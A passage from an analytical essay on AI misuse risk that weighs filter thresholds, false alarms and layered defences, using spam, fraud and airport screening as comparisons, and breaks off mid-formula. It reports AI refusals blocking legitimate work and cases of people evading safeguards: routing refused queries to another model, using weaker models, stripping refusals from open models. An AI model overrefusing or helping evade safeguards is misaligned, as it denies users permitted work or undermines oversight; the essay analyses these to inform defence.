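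This difference has a large effect on the answer. Suppose there is a 90 per cent chance that a lone attacker can never succeed, so that *r* is 0, and a 10 per cent chance that *r* is 10 per cent. The average is still 1 per cent, but the chance that at least one of ten attackers succeeds within ten years is now only about 10 per cent, because there is a 90 per cent chance that none of them can. A sceptic who calls the figure of 63 per cent alarmist is therefore right if our uncertainty is mostly about whether the attack is possible. But a 10 per cent chance of success is still far from a guarantee of safety, and more harmless users would not reduce it.

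Both models also treat the inputs as fixed and every success as equally bad. *Non-Great-Power Conflict and AI Risk* (2026) instead splits the expected harm from catastrophic terrorism into the rate of attempts, the rate of success and the severity of an attack. It finds that more wars outside the great powers would probably raise the expected harm, mainly because the spread of AI capabilities and AI help with planning would raise the success rate, so *M* and *r* can rise together.

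### Is the residual fixed, and is the world vulnerable?

One objection to Bostrom is that he says little about who belongs to the residual. The astronomer Ćirković, in *Metatechnological mapping and the Ye Wenjie effect*, warns against treating it as a fixed list of people. He asks instead what experiences put someone on it, and proposes that totalitarianism is an important one. The effect is named after a character in Liu Cixin's novel *The Three-Body Problem*, an astrophysicist who sees Red Guards beat her father to death and later invites aliens to invade the Earth. A novel is poor evidence for how large the effect is, but the general point seems right. The well-intentioned majority may be able to reduce the danger before any attack is planned, because a society that brutalises fewer people may have a smaller *M*. Ćirković adds that expanded surveillance could itself radicalise people,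 even if those who run it mean well.

He also thinks Bostrom's comparison of invention to drawing balls from an urn, hoping none is black, is crude. Engineers develop technologies step by step from what they already have, so experts could map what is coming and find the dangerous areas in advance, much as a mechanic knows which parts of a car tend to fail. That would give defenders more time. But the most dangerous discoveries may be the ones least connected to existing knowledge, an objection Ćirković acknowledges a critic might raise.

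Nielsen (2023), in *Notes on the Vulnerable World Hypothesis*, contrasts Bostrom's hypothesis with a "Friendly World Hypothesis", which holds that humanity is extremely unlikely to acquire capabilities that make its end nearly inevitable, even under semi-anarchic conditions. Nielsen implicitly believed the friendly hypothesis for most of his life, but now takes both seriously and sees a range of positions between them. One argument for the friendly view is that if ruin were easy, it would already have happened by chance. Nielsen replies that random search is very slow, whereas an adversary who understands the subject can go straight to the dangerous part. He adds that whether an easy route to catastrophe exists does not depend on physics alone. A molecule that would cause a pandemic in one population may do little in another whose immune systems can already make the right antibodies. This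 supports the friendly view, since defenders can change a population's immunity.

A few per cent chance of devastation would show that a well-intentioned majority does not guarantee safety. The argument therefore holds even if Bostrom's hypothesis, that devastation becomes extremely likely, is false.

### Good intentions can fail too

The dangerous people discussed so far have all been malicious. In *The Unilateralist's Curse and the Case for a Principle of Conformity* (2016), Bostrom, Thomas Douglas and Anders Sandberg show that a group in which everyone means well can do harm in much the same way. Suppose several people can each act alone in a way that affects them all, and each makes an honest but imperfect estimate of whether the action would do more good than harm. If each acts on their own estimate, the most optimistic estimate determines whether the action is taken.

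"The Unilateralist's Curse and the Case for a Principle of Conformity" gives the hypothetical example of a group of scientists who work on an HIV vaccine and accidentally create a variant that spreads through the air. Publishing the result might help people develop defences, but it might also help someone make a weapon. Most of the group think publishing is too risky. One member disagrees and mentions the result at a conference, and soon the details are widely known.

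The formula for malicious actors also applies to well-intentioned people who make mistakes. If publication is harmful and each of 20 scientists has a 5 per cent chance of wrongly judging it beneficial, the chance that at least one publishes is 1 − 0.95<sup>20</sup>, or 64 per cent. With 100 scientists it is over 99 per cent. Adding well-intentioned people therefore increases the risk when each can publish alone. If the 20 scientists voted and followed the result, a wrong decision would be extremely unlikely, at least if their errors were independent. Colleagues who read the same papers will often make the same mistake, which makes the vote less reliable but also makes it somewhat less likely that at least one scientist publishes.

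In 1939, Szilard tried to persuade physicists to keep quiet about results that bore on a chain reaction. Enrico Fermi in New York reluctantly agreed. Frédéric Joliot-Curie in Paris did not, and in April his group published its measurement of the neutrons that fission releases. Within days, two physical chemists in Hamburg wrote to the German War Office about nuclear explosives. Germany never built a bomb, so publishing did less harm than Szilard feared, but he could not have known that. Joliot-Curie opposed Nazi Germany and later joined the French Resistance.

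Bostrom, Douglas and Sandberg recommend that people who can act alone give weight to the judgement of others who could have acted and chose not to. A lone dissenter is sometimes right, and a rule of silence can suppress useful work. The three claim only that unilateral actions happen more often than they should when everyone follows their own estimate. This applies to any release that nobody can take back, including the release of an AI model's weights.

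### Do intent and ability meet?

The usual example of this dangerous minority is Aum Shinrikyo, a wealthy Japanese religious movement whose members included trained scientists. In March 1995, members released the nerve agent sarin on the Tokyo subway, killing 13 people and injuring thousands. They had also tried several times to spread biological agents, without causing any known deaths. According to Bostrom, Aum and al-Qaeda both sought nuclear and biological weapons and would probably have used them.

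Aum thus supports the premise that such people exist but counts against the premise that they have the means, at least in the 1990s. Its scientists had years to work and failed at the biological part. Another reason for optimism, given in The Cipher Brief's *25 Years After 9/11, the Next Global Shock Could be Worse* (2026), is that a chemical or biological attack is so complex that security services should become aware of the planning. Aum fits this argument poorly, because its members killed people with sarin in the city of Matsumoto almost nine months before the Tokyo attack, and the police did not stop them in between. The Cipher Brief's answer is that services have become much better at monitoring since 2001, which is probably true.

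Mass-casualty attacks with biological weapons have remained rare. Homeland Security Newswire's *History of Hype and the Possibility of a Dystopian Future* recalls that the Bush administration was preoccupied with terrorists who might use weapons of mass destruction, but that terrorists experimented only with crude ones of low lethality. Most terrorists prefer proven methods, because testing something new costs money and exposes a group to infiltration. Exame's *Uma faca de três gumes* (2026) reports that Daniel Byman and V.S. Subrahmanian of the Center for Strategic and International Studies (CSIS), a Washington think tank, found that guns, improvised explosives and vehicles account for over 80 per cent of attacks in the past decade. CSIS's *Artificial Intelligence and the Future of Terrorism* therefore expects the effect of AI on terrorism to be "cumulative rather than revolutionary".

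This record may exist because the same person seldom has both the desire to kill on a vast scale and the skill to do it. A researcher writing in War on the Rocks estimates that tens of thousands of workers have the laboratory skills to recover a virus. If 50,000 people have the skill and Bostrom's one in a million of them has the intent, the expected number with both is 0.05, so there is probably nobody. If a technology gave the same ability to 50 million people, the expected number would be 50. The claim that intent and skill seldom coincide is therefore strong only while skill is scarce.

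The multiplication assumes that skilled workers are as likely as anyone else to be in the ill-intentioned minority. They may be less likely, since they have careers to lose. But the most lethal biological attack in American history, the anthrax letters that killed five people in 2001, is a reason not to rely on this. The FBI concluded that the sender was a scientist at the army's own biodefence laboratory, though he died before any trial, and a later scientific review found that the laboratory evidence alone could not settle the matter.

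Whether AI is spreading the skill is less clear than the alarm about it suggests. War on the Rocks describes a trial in which over a hundred people, including college students, attempted four laboratory tasks that stand in for work with viruses. They were randomly assigned to use either large language models or the internet without them. A few people in each group succeeded, and the models did not change the overall success rate. However, the trial used systems of the GPT-5 generation, and developers have since released much stronger ones. According to the article, the team needed for this kind of work will probably shrink, because specialised design tools now produce far more designs that work. About one designed protein in a thousand bound to its target in 2022, compared with about half in 2025, though the laboratory work still required trained people.

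The best evidence of people with violent aims using AI involves ordinary weapons. Homeland Security Newswire's *Terrorists Aren’t Waiting for AI Safety to Catch Up* describes interviews with 27 former members of Boko Haram, the Nigerian jihadist group, who said the group had used leading AI systems since 2023 to study failed attacks, develop tactics and make its weapons deadlier. The group's intent is clear, and its ability is evidently growing. The interviewer adds that these uses have not reached the level of the mass-casualty attacks that AI safety experts warn about.

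### Anthropic's five biology cases

Evidence closer to the worst case comes from Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (10 September 2026), which includes five cases of scientists using Claude for work that could also serve biological weapons. Three cases concerned viruses (chikungunya, bird flu and the family that includes smallpox), and two concerned toxins. In all five, the scientists used hidden or indirect access, and several of the projects had links to state institutions.

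The chikungunya case is the most informative about defences. Anthropic's filter blocked a request for help with a grant application. The proposed research, at a military institute, would have made the virus spread more easily and evade immunity. Investigators found that the request came through a platform serving dozens of researchers in countries where Anthropic does not offer Claude. The platform's developer had set it up so that questions Claude would refuse went to another company's model. Anthropic banned the accounts in May, but the operator was back within days. This is a weakest-link problem, since one company's refusal sent the work elsewhere.

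The bird flu researcher exchanged thousands of messages with two of Anthropic's weakest models because filters on the stronger ones blocked such content. Anthropic judged that the help was mostly clerical. In the two toxin cases, the filter let nearly everything through by design. It is meant to keep novices away from known weapons that could cause a catastrophe, and these cases involved expert work on new compounds with plausible medical uses.

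None of this establishes that anyone meant harm. According to CBS News' *Anthropic says it disrupted scientists using Claude AI for possible biological weapons*, Anthropic said it could not "assert that they intended harm". The company also does not take the cases as evidence that biological threats with Claude's help are imminent. In The New York Times' *Anthropic says it blocked possible efforts to build biological weapons*, Jacob Klein, Anthropic's head of threat intelligence, said nobody had announced that they wanted to build a weapon and kill everyone.

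Outside experts disagree about how to interpret the cases. Gregory Koblentz, a biodefence scholar at George Mason University, told Gounder (2026), in *Anthropic report*, that all the pathogens were existing public health threats and that armies study diseases to protect their own troops. He said that hiding one's identity can be a sign of a weapons programme, but can also mean that a scientist wants the best tools and lives in a country without access to them. The virologist Kristian Andersen considers many, if not all, of the experiments to be basic biology, often on mutations already seen in nature, according to Dnews' *Μπορεί η AI να βοηθήσει στη δημιουργία βιολογικών όπλων;*. Wain-Hobson, in *Anthropic Park*, argues instead that the chikungunya work could not produce anything useful, so the only reason to do it today is to threaten or do harm. His conclusion depends on whether such research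 is ever worthwhile, which has long been disputed, and scientists who believe it is could do the same work in good faith.

David Stiefel of the Nuclear Threat Initiative, a non-profit, concludes in *People Are Trying to Misuse AI. That's Exactly Why Safeguards Matter* that there is now clear evidence that some people will try to misuse AI. Anthropic's cases of hacking and fraud clearly support this conclusion, but the five biology cases do not, because nobody has shown that the scientists were trying to misuse anything.

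The cases also don't give an estimate of *M*. Anthropic can count only the people it noticed using its models. When it examined 30 days of activity linked to what it calls adversarial state institutions, it found about 35 research efforts, most of them ordinary civilian science. These people were also professionals in institutions, not members of the residual acting alone. The cases do show that skilled people who want AI's help with dangerous biology will go to some trouble to get around a refusal. A skilled person with worse intentions would presumably do the same.

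### A forecast of the first major attack

In October 2026 Stephen Casper, Max Kamachee, Jordi Weinstock and Antonia Juelich published *A Pre-mortem on The First Major AI-Enabled Terrorism Event* at Harvard's Belfer Center. In a pre-mortem, people imagine that something has already gone wrong and ask how it happened. The paper ends with nine falsifiable predictions and two hypothetical scenarios.

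Casper says in Harvard Gazette's *Is it already too late to reduce catastrophic AI risk?* (2026) that he expects a first major event to involve biology, chemistry or computer attacks, the areas that AI companies and government institutes already watch. He thinks it will probably come from an open-weight model or from a closed one with poor safeguards. In his view, a developer that uses every available safeguard can make a closed model very secure against misuse, though not perfectly so. In the formula, *r* is highest for the least protected model. Casper says that users routinely remove the refusals from open models and upload the results, and that about 15,000 of these modified models are available.

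When asked whether an event was inevitable, he answered, "Something's eventually going to happen." He sees credible risks within months, or a year or two, if not already. But the threshold for his prediction is much lower than catastrophic misuse. The pre-mortem counts any terrorist incident with more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than a billion dollars in damage, and society has survived many attacks of that size. If the prediction came true, it would confirm that some malicious people have both access and a fair chance of success, but it would be little evidence of their chance of killing millions.

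Casper is most specific about computer security. Based on how far open models usually lag, he says an open model with the hacking ability of Anthropic's Mythos 5 might appear by about Christmas 2026. He is much less certain about biology and chemistry, where researchers publish less and no major incident has yet occurred. People consulted AI models about toxic compounds before an attack in India, which shows that the models have some capability, but he does not know how much they could help someone who used them to their full capability.

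## Why a spam filter may fail daily and some defences may not fail once

LeCun told his audience in Paris that people had fixed the problem of spam. Spam filtering is one of the most successful defences in everyday use, but it still fails all the time. Elie Bursztein of Google writes in *How to handle mistakes while using AI to block attacks* (2018) that Gmail's filter let through 0.1 per cent of spam, and in *Why AI is the key to robust anti-abuse defenses* (2018) that it scanned hundreds of billions of emails a week. If only a tenth of those were spam, at least 20 million unwanted messages reached inboxes every week, yet hardly anyone would call the filter a failure.

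The third step of the argument against relying on the majority is that other people's good conduct does not cancel the harm from one successful attack. Spam filtering is different because the messages a filter stops more than make up for the ones it misses. Whether successes can make up for misses depends on how much harm each kind of mistake does, and this also determines how readily a filter should block messages.

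### How a filter scores mail

*A Plan for Spam* (2002) describes Paul Graham's attempts to stop spam by writing rules, which is how most programmers begin. A rule that looked for the word "click" caught 79.7 per cent of his spam and wrongly caught 1.2 per cent of his other mail. The last few per cent of spam were very hard to recognise, and stricter rules produced more false alarms.

Graham then collected about 4,000 spam messages and 4,000 ordinary ones and counted how often each word occurred in each pile. A word's score is roughly the share of its appearances that come from spam, except that he doubled the ordinary count to help avoid false alarms. A word that appears 40 times in spam and 5 times in ordinary mail therefore scores 40/(40 + 10), or 80 per cent. He kept all scores between 1 and 99 per cent.

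For each new message, the program picks the 15 words whose scores are furthest from 50 per cent. It combines their scores *s*<sub>1</sub>, *s*<sub>2</sub> and so on into one probability that the message is spam, treating the words as independent pieces of evidence:

*s*<sub>1</sub>*s*<sub>2</sub>… / (*s*<sub>1</sub>*s*<sub>2</sub>… + (1 − *s*<sub>1</sub>)(1 − *s*<sub>2</sub>)…).

Based on Graham's mail, his spam filter scored "madam" at 99 per cent and "describe" at 1 per cent, so a message with only those two words would score exactly 50 per cent. The filter missed fewer than 5 spam messages in 1,000 and stopped no legitimate mail. One spam that got through happened to contain words such as "perl" and "python", which were common in his correspondence about programming.

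He blocked everything above 90 per cent, but remarked that the exact figure hardly mattered because few messages scored near the middle. Spam is easy to sort this way because sales pitches don't look much like letters from friends. But a request from someone planning an attack with a virus can look very much like one from someone developing a vaccine.

### Where the threshold comes from

Let *p* be the probability that a message is harmful, *C*<sub>f</sub> the cost of a false alarm and *C*<sub>m</sub> the cost of a miss. Blocking the message has an expected cost of (1 − *p*)*C*<sub>f</sub>, and letting it through has an expected cost of *pC*<sub>m</sub>. Blocking is cheaper when

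*p* > *C*<sub>f</sub> / (*C*<sub>f</sub> + *C*<sub>m</sub>).

*The Foundations of Cost-Sensitive Learning* (Elkan, 2001) derives a general version of this rule that also accounts for the costs and benefits of correct decisions. Elkan points out that it can be best to act as if something were true even when it is probably false. For example, a bank may be right to refuse a large card payment that is probably legitimate.

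Suppose that losing a real email costs the recipient $10 and that a missed spam costs $0.01, the value of the second it takes to delete at $36 an hour. The filter should then delete a message only if the probability that it is spam is above 10/10.01, or 99.9 per cent.

Now suppose that the filter guards an AI model against requests that could contribute to a catastrophe. A false alarm still costs $10, the catastrophe would cost $10 billion, and one miss in 10,000 leads to it. The expected cost of a miss is then $1 million, so the threshold for blocking is 10/1,000,010, or about one in 100,000. These inputs are illustrative, and $10 billion is a low figure for a harm that society could not absorb. A higher figure would lower the threshold further. The filter would deliver an email that scored 5 per cent, but it would block a request with the same score, which is 5,000 times the threshold.

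Whether a false alarm or a miss is the worse error depends on what a classifier is used for. In spam filtering, Graham thought false alarms so much worse that he compared a filter that produces them to "an acne cure that carries a risk of death to the patient". His follow-up, *Better Bayesian Filtering*, argued that they should count as a different kind of error. According to Bursztein, Gmail's designers agreed with him and accepted a miss rate of 0.1 per cent, twice the false-alarm rate of 0.05 per cent. Bursztein recommends the opposite priority for account recovery, where a classifier decides whether to let someone who has lost a password back in, because admitting a hacker is much worse than turning away the owner, who can appeal.

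The threshold also depends on what happens after a false alarm, as Androutsopoulos, Paliouras and colleagues showed in *Learning to Filter Spam E-Mail*. If a filter deletes what it blocks, they consider one blocked legitimate message as bad as 999 missed spams, which gives a threshold of 99.9 per cent. If it returns the message and asks the sender to resend it to a private address, one blocked legitimate message might be as bad as 9 missed spams, and the threshold 90 per cent. If it only marks the message as suspicious, the two mistakes are about equally bad and the threshold is 50 per cent. *An evaluation of Naive Bayesian anti-spam filtering* concluded that such a filter was not viable when it deleted blocked mail, but helped once people could recover from its mistakes.

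Moving a filter's threshold to reduce misses increases false alarms. Bursztein illustrates this with invented figures in which reducing misses from 0.3 to 0.2 per cent raises false alarms from 0.3 to 0.42 per cent, and reducing misses again to 0.1 per cent raises false alarms to 2 per cent. Each further reduction adds more false alarms than the last, and a filter against catastrophic misuse has to operate at a very low miss rate, where false alarms rise fastest.

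### When attacks are rare

Nearly everyone who uses an AI model is harmless, which makes false alarms a much bigger problem. Stefan Axelsson explained why in *The Base-Rate Fallacy and its Implications for the Difficulty of Intrusion Detection* (1999), a paper about software that detects break-ins to computer systems. In the standard medical illustration, one person in 10,000 has a disease, and a test is right 99 per cent of the time for the sick and the healthy alike. Among a million people, 99 of the 100 who are ill test positive, but so do 9,999 of the healthy, so someone who tests positive has only about a 1 per cent chance of being ill.

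*Intrusion Detection* (Beznosov, 2012), a set of lecture slides, reproduces Axelsson's figures for a computer system that writes a million log records a day, of which 20 come from two break-ins. Even if the software detected all 20 and raised a false alarm on only one harmless record in 100,000, a third of its alarms would be false. If it raised a false alarm on one harmless record in 1,000, about 98 per cent of its alarms would be false. Axelsson expected the person on duty to learn to ignore the alarms long before that point, and concluded that the false alarm rate limits such a system.

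An AI service has the same problem on a larger scale. Suppose it receives a billion requests, of which 100 are malicious. Its filter stops 99 per cent of the malicious requests and 0.1 per cent of the harmless ones. The filter therefore stops 99 malicious requests and lets one through. It also stops about a million harmless ones, so only about one in 10,000 blocked requests is malicious. Checking every blocked request by hand, at a minute each, would take about 2,000 people a full working day.

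Blocking all those requests is still the right decision if the assumptions behind the threshold are right, because the one in 10,000 chance that an alarm is real is ten times the threshold of one in 100,000. Someone who looked only at the alarms would conclude that the filter was nearly useless, since almost all of them are false. Harmless users are the vast majority, so they trigger almost all the alarms and bear almost all the burden of the defence.

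For an email service, one miss in a billion messages would be an excellent result. If the AI service received a billion requests with this mix every day, the daily miss would have one chance in 10,000 of leading to a catastrophe. The chance of at least one catastrophe would be 3.6 per cent over a year and 31 per cent over ten years, if each day's risk is independent and nothing improves. The 99 per cent detection rate also applies to each request, so someone who could make 100 independent attempts would have a 63 per cent chance of getting at least one past the filter, unless the company noticed the failed attempts and closed the account.

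### What makes spam forgiving

Each missed spam message wastes a second of the recipient's time, and the recipient can undo most of the damage by deleting it. One missed message does not make the others worse, so the harm adds up in proportion to the number missed. A filter that stops 999 messages in 1,000 therefore removes 99.9 per cent of the harm, and it makes sense to weigh its successes against its failures. This is the total-effort case, in which a large and well-equipped majority does best.

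The delete key can also improve the filter. Graham proposed giving each user two delete buttons, one of them for spam, so that the filter would learn from every miss. If spammers misspell a word to get past it, the misspelling soon becomes stronger evidence of spam than the original word was. Well-meaning email users can therefore protect one another, since their reports can help stop later spam.

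Spammers are also unusually easy to discourage. Graham estimated that spam gets at best 15 responses per million messages, compared with 3,000 per million for a mailed catalogue. Spam is profitable only because sending it costs almost nothing, so a filter that lowers the response rate far enough puts some spammers out of business even if it does not stop every message. A person who wants to cause one catastrophe does not depend on a profit margin, so a filter cannot discourage them in this way.

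The biggest difference between spam and misuse of an AI model is how people discover what a filter missed. Spam that gets through reaches its recipient, who will recognise it. When a filter misses a dangerous request, the user gets a helpful answer and has no reason to complain. *Scaling Misuse Detection with Self-Assessment* (Zhang, Xia and colleagues, 2026) describes a method in which Claude assesses each conversation after responding to it, and reports that since June the method has revealed large-scale misuse that Anthropic's other methods had not identified.

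Developers can learn from staged attacks instead of real ones. In *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026), Anthropic invites security researchers to submit possible ways around the model's cyber safeguards and says it wants to find serious ones before malicious users do. Like spam that a user can delete, a staged attack can expose a weakness without serious harm, but the testers have to think of the attack before an attacker does. If only one miss in 10,000 leads to a catastrophe, defenders could also learn from the other 9,999, provided they find them.

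### Payment fraud, moderation and airports

Banks lose money to fraud every day and stay in business. In Elkan's example, refusing a legitimate card payment costs the bank $20 in annoyance, refusing a fraudulent one gains it $20, approving a legitimate one earns 2 per cent of the amount, and approving a fraudulent one loses the whole amount. The bank should refuse a payment of *x* dollars when the probability of fraud is at least

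(20 + 0.02*x*) / (40 + 1.02*x*).

The threshold is about 40 per cent for a $10 payment and 4 per cent for a $1,000 one. So the bank should be more suspicious of larger payments, as the case of catastrophe would suggest. However, the threshold never falls below about 2 per cent, because the profit on a legitimate payment grows along with the possible loss. No single payment can cost the bank more than its amount, and the bank can cover a predictable total of losses out of its fees. In this respect fraud is like spam, though the losses are larger. The comparison would fail for a theft big enough to bankrupt the bank, which is one reason to cap the size of a payment.

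Content moderation, the example LeCun chose, also mostly resembles spam. According to Bursztein, *The New York Times* announced in September 2017 that it would close comment sections because it could not keep up with trolls. A system from Google and its sister company Jigsaw then began scoring the 11,000 comments that arrived each day, so that reviewers could concentrate on the likely toxic ones. The newspaper no longer had to block everything, and it reopened the comments and extended them to many more articles.

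Such a filter still blocks a lot of innocent speech when the volume is high. Kellan Elliott-McCrea calculated in 2011, in a post that Muffett quotes in *Cost of false positives*, that a spam detector with 99 per cent accuracy would wrongly flag about 2 million tweets a day. Platforms can reduce the damage by reviewing what they have flagged. *SIRF* (2026) describes an industrial system for controlling risky content in which a second model reverses about a fifth of the first model's false alarms and leaves uncertain cases restricted.

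Moderation differs from spam filtering when one post can do lasting harm. Removing a video of an attack after an hour does not help much if thousands of people have already copied it, and a platform that removes 99.9 per cent of the copies of a dangerous set of instructions has still published them. Each removal reduces the number of readers, but it does not make up for a copy that reaches someone who will use it to do harm.

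Airport screening is the closest of the three to catastrophic misuse, because one missed bomb can destroy an aircraft. It also has the cheapest false alarms. If searching a bag costs $5 in time and wages and a missed bomb costs $1 billion, it is worth searching any bag with more than a one in 200 million chance of containing a bomb. That helps explain why airports screen everyone. Refusing to let a passenger fly might cost $500, which raises the threshold for refusal to one in 2 million, so staff search first and refuse only if they find something.

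Even so, the screening is far from perfect. In 2015 American news organisations reported that undercover testers had carried mock explosives or banned weapons past airport screeners in 67 of 70 attempts. Attackers were not regularly bringing down planes, so much of the safety must have come from the small number of people trying and from other defences, such as intelligence work and locked cockpit doors. On one morning in September 2001, 19 hijackers boarded four flights and killed nearly 3,000 people. The millions of honest passengers who had passed through the same checkpoints that year did not offset those deaths.

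### False alarms in AI misuse filters

AI companies now use similar filters. They usually rely on classifiers, smaller AI systems that read a user's request and the model's answer and block anything that looks too dangerous. Among these companies, Anthropic has published some of the most detailed figures on false alarms.

*Constitutional Classifiers* (2025) reports that Anthropic's first full system for blocking help with chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons raised the refusal rate by 0.38 percentage points, or about 19 of the 5,000 conversations sampled from its chatbot service. A newer system with the same purpose, described in *Constitutional Classifiers++* (Cunningham, Wei and colleagues, 2026), flagged 0.05 per cent of requests when it ran on the real traffic of Claude Sonnet 4.5 throughout December 2025.

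Differences in traffic or tuning may explain much of the nearly eightfold fall from 0.38 to 0.05 per cent, because Cunningham and colleagues also report a figure of 0.073 per cent for their own version of the older design. The 0.05 per cent is not strictly a false-alarm rate, since it includes any flagged requests that were truly dangerous. But if dangerous requests are as rare as in the example above, nearly all of the 500,000 flags in a billion requests must be false.

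Anthropic chose a very different setting for Claude Fable 5, a model it released in June 2026 with the abilities of the restricted Mythos 5 behind stricter safeguards. When a classifier blocks a request, a less capable Claude model answers instead. Interconnects' *Claude Fable 5 and new AI safety fables* quotes Anthropic's early figure that fewer than 5 per cent of sessions involved such a fallback. That figure counts sessions, so it cannot be compared directly with 0.05 per cent of requests, but users noticed the difference and soon shared examples online. Understanding AI's *Anthropic's Fable is the most locked-down public model we've ever seen* reported that Anthropic was working to reduce false alarms but was unlikely to give up its strict approach. *Claude's Benchmark Problems* reports that with the safeguards on, Fable's score on a graduate-level science test fell from 93.18 to 55.56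 per cent.

Anthropic's classifiers deliberately block some requests that are probably harmless. Anthropic calls these requests a "safety margin" and says it made the margin much larger for Fable 5 than for any earlier model. *Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards* (2026) explains that Anthropic launched the model with almost all biology queries blocked because misuse in that field could be catastrophic. This reasoning matches the threshold formula, though Anthropic does not publish the figures it assumed for the harm from each kind of error.

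The company has since reduced false alarms several times. In August it rewrote the biology classifier's rules and cut biology fallbacks by about 85 per cent in its tests, while still blocking professional work in virology, toxicology and molecular design. Help Net Security's *Claude Mythos 5.2 arrives with stronger bug hunting and less sandbox-breaking behavior* (2026) reports that Fable 5.2, released in November, blocked about 55 per cent fewer requests than Fable 5.1, including about 60 per cent fewer in cybersecurity and 40 per cent fewer in biology. Anthropic says the safeguards are as robust as before. If so, the classifiers have become better at telling harmless requests from dangerous ones, because a higher threshold alone would have let more dangerous requests through.

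The change in June, by contrast, made the safeguards stricter. After researchers at Amazon found a way to get Fable 5 to identify software vulnerabilities, Anthropic trained a new classifier that blocked their technique in over 99 per cent of cases. Anthropic acknowledged that the classifier would also flag more harmless coding.

Models can also refuse requests without a separate classifier, but they sometimes refuse the wrong ones. *BioFirewall* (2026) gave several models 100 stand-ins for toxins and 100 harmless sequences to screen. Claude Sonnet 5 refused 57 of the toxin stand-ins and 37 of the harmless sequences, Claude Opus 4.8 refused 71 and 18, and Claude Haiku 4.5 refused none.

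A filter that only flags conversations for later review can tolerate more false alarms. Zhang and colleagues' self-assessment method flagged 78 per cent of the conversations that a stronger classifier considered potentially harmful, and 94 per cent of the high-priority ones, with false alarms on 1 per cent of the rest. These figures leave out harmful conversations that both methods missed. Business Today's *Anthropic explains how Claude flags conversations that may involve harmful activity* notes that the method blocks nothing. With a billion conversations, a 1 per cent rate would produce about 10 million false alarms, which is manageable only because the method ranks conversations by priority, so investigators can start at the top.

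### Blocking everything

The formula does not usually imply that a company should block every request, even though a miss can lead to a catastrophe and every request has some tiny chance of being malicious. If it did, a critic could fairly say that the argument proves too much. In the example with a billion requests, a request that the filter passes has only about one chance in a billion of being malicious, far below the threshold of one in 100,000. The total costs are below, first for a catastrophe of $10 billion and then for one of $100 trillion, which is roughly a year's output of the world economy.

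| Policy | Harmless requests blocked | Malicious requests let through | Expected cost, $10 billion catastrophe | Expected cost, $100 trillion catastrophe |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No filter | 0 | 100 | $100 million | $1 trillion |
| Filter | 1 million | 1 | $11 million | $10.01 billion |
| Block everything | 1 billion | 0 | $10 billion | $10 billion |

With the smaller catastrophe, blocking everything costs about 900 times as much as using the filter. With the larger one, the two cost almost the same, so the objection has some force. Someone who thinks a single miss has one chance in 10,000 of destroying a year of world output should be willing to switch the service off unless the filter improves. The critic can reject those inputs, but must then dispute how likely and how bad the catastrophe is, since the reasoning is sound.

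A company can avoid the choice by reserving the low threshold for the few subjects where a miss could be catastrophic. It can also make each false alarm less disruptive, as airports do by searching a bag before turning away its owner. One way to do this is to fall back to a weaker model when a request is flagged. *Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5 The System Card* argues that a user who gets the weaker model 5 per cent of the time should compare this with getting it 100 per cent of the time, because Anthropic was never going to offer everyone the unprotected model. Verified access for professional biologists and security researchers reduces the disruption further.

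Another possibility is to wait for more evidence before acting. *Intrusion-Detection Policies for IT Security Breaches* proposes "waiting-time policies" because acting on every alarm is costly, while ignoring alarms makes a detection system useless. Waiting is reasonable against an attacker who needs many steps, since fifty odd requests in a month are stronger evidence than one, but it doesn't help if a single answer gives the attacker everything they need.

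A false alarm can also cost more than $10. Anthropic points out that scientists have to grow a pathogen to make a live vaccine against it, and that the blood-pressure drug captopril came from research on snake venom. If a blocked request costs a drug researcher $1,000 of work, the threshold in the example rises from one in 100,000 to about one in 1,000. Refusals have also frustrated people who defend or repair computer systems. Tom's Hardware's *Anthropic's Claude AI blocks video game cloning and reverse-engineering* reports that self-described game developers complained that Claude had blocked security reviews of their own games. IBTimes UK's *OpenAI and Anthropic AI Tools Restrict Users Trying to Remove Surveillance Ads* reports that an OpenAI engineer described similar blocks by his company's coding tool as largely accidental.

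In the same article, security consultant Matt Brown said that overcautious safeguards were encouraging him to invest in other models. He used GLM 5.3, an open-weight model, to examine a gas monitor attached to his own propane tank. If legitimate users can switch so easily, malicious ones can too, which weakens the case for blocking everything at a single company. Let *s* be the share of blocked malicious users who cannot get equivalent help elsewhere. The benefit of blocking a malicious request is only *sC*<sub>m</sub>, and the threshold becomes *C*<sub>f</sub> / (*C*<sub>f</sub> + *sC*<sub>m</sub>). In the example, the threshold is one in 100,000 if no malicious users can switch, and about one in 1,000 if 99 out of 100 can.

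## Layers of defence and the failures they share

A malicious user who gets a dangerous answer past a company's filter may still have to buy materials from a supplier who checks customers, do difficult laboratory work and escape the notice of the police before anyone is harmed. Defence in depth means placing several defences in series like this, so that harm follows only if all of them fail. It is a serious answer to the fourth step of the argument against relying on the majority, which holds that over many attempts an imperfect defence lets at least one through. Several imperfect layers can together be very hard to beat. This also supports LeCun's case, since a large and wealthy majority can afford more layers.

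A single defence that stops 999 of every 1,000 attempts has a 63 per cent chance of failing at least once in 1,000 attempts. If a second defence of the same quality stands behind it, and the two fail independently, only one attempt in a million gets past both. The chance of a breach in 1,000 attempts falls to 0.1 per cent.

### From reactors to Swiss cheese

Reactor designers adopted defence in depth early. A typical nuclear plant holds its radioactive material in solid fuel pellets inside sealed metal tubes, inside a steel vessel, inside a containment building. Other systems shut the reactor down and cool it, and local authorities plan for an evacuation in case everything else fails.

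In the best-known picture of layered defence, the British psychologist James Reason compared each defence to a slice of Swiss cheese, with holes for its weaknesses. An accident happens when the holes in every slice line up. The holes open, close and move as people make slips or skip procedures. Some come from decisions that designers and managers made years earlier, and nobody notices them until something else goes wrong.

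AI developers have adopted layered defence, which Bengio, Clare and colleagues (2025) illustrate with Reason's Swiss cheese model in *International AI Safety Report*. They describe three technical layers: training that makes a model refuse dangerous requests, filters around the model, and monitoring after release. Society's capacity to absorb harm is a fourth layer. One layer is not enough, because attackers who wrote inputs designed to circumvent a model's safeguards still succeeded about half the time when they had ten tries, which implies about a 7 per cent chance of success per try if the tries were independent.

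The picture suits accidents better than attacks, because in an accident nobody is looking for the holes.

### How layers multiply

Andrew Lohn of Georgetown University studies whether layered defences could withstand AI that launches huge numbers of attacks. Most mass attacks on computers today repeat one technique, so a defence that stops one copy usually stops them all. AI could make every attempt different, so each would have its own chance of getting through.

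Lohn (2026), in *Defending Against Intelligent Attackers at Large Scales*, lets *p* be the probability that an attempt gets past any one defence, *n* the number of defences and *N* the number of attempts. One attempt beats all the defences with probability *p*<sup>*n*</sup>, so the chance of at least one breach is

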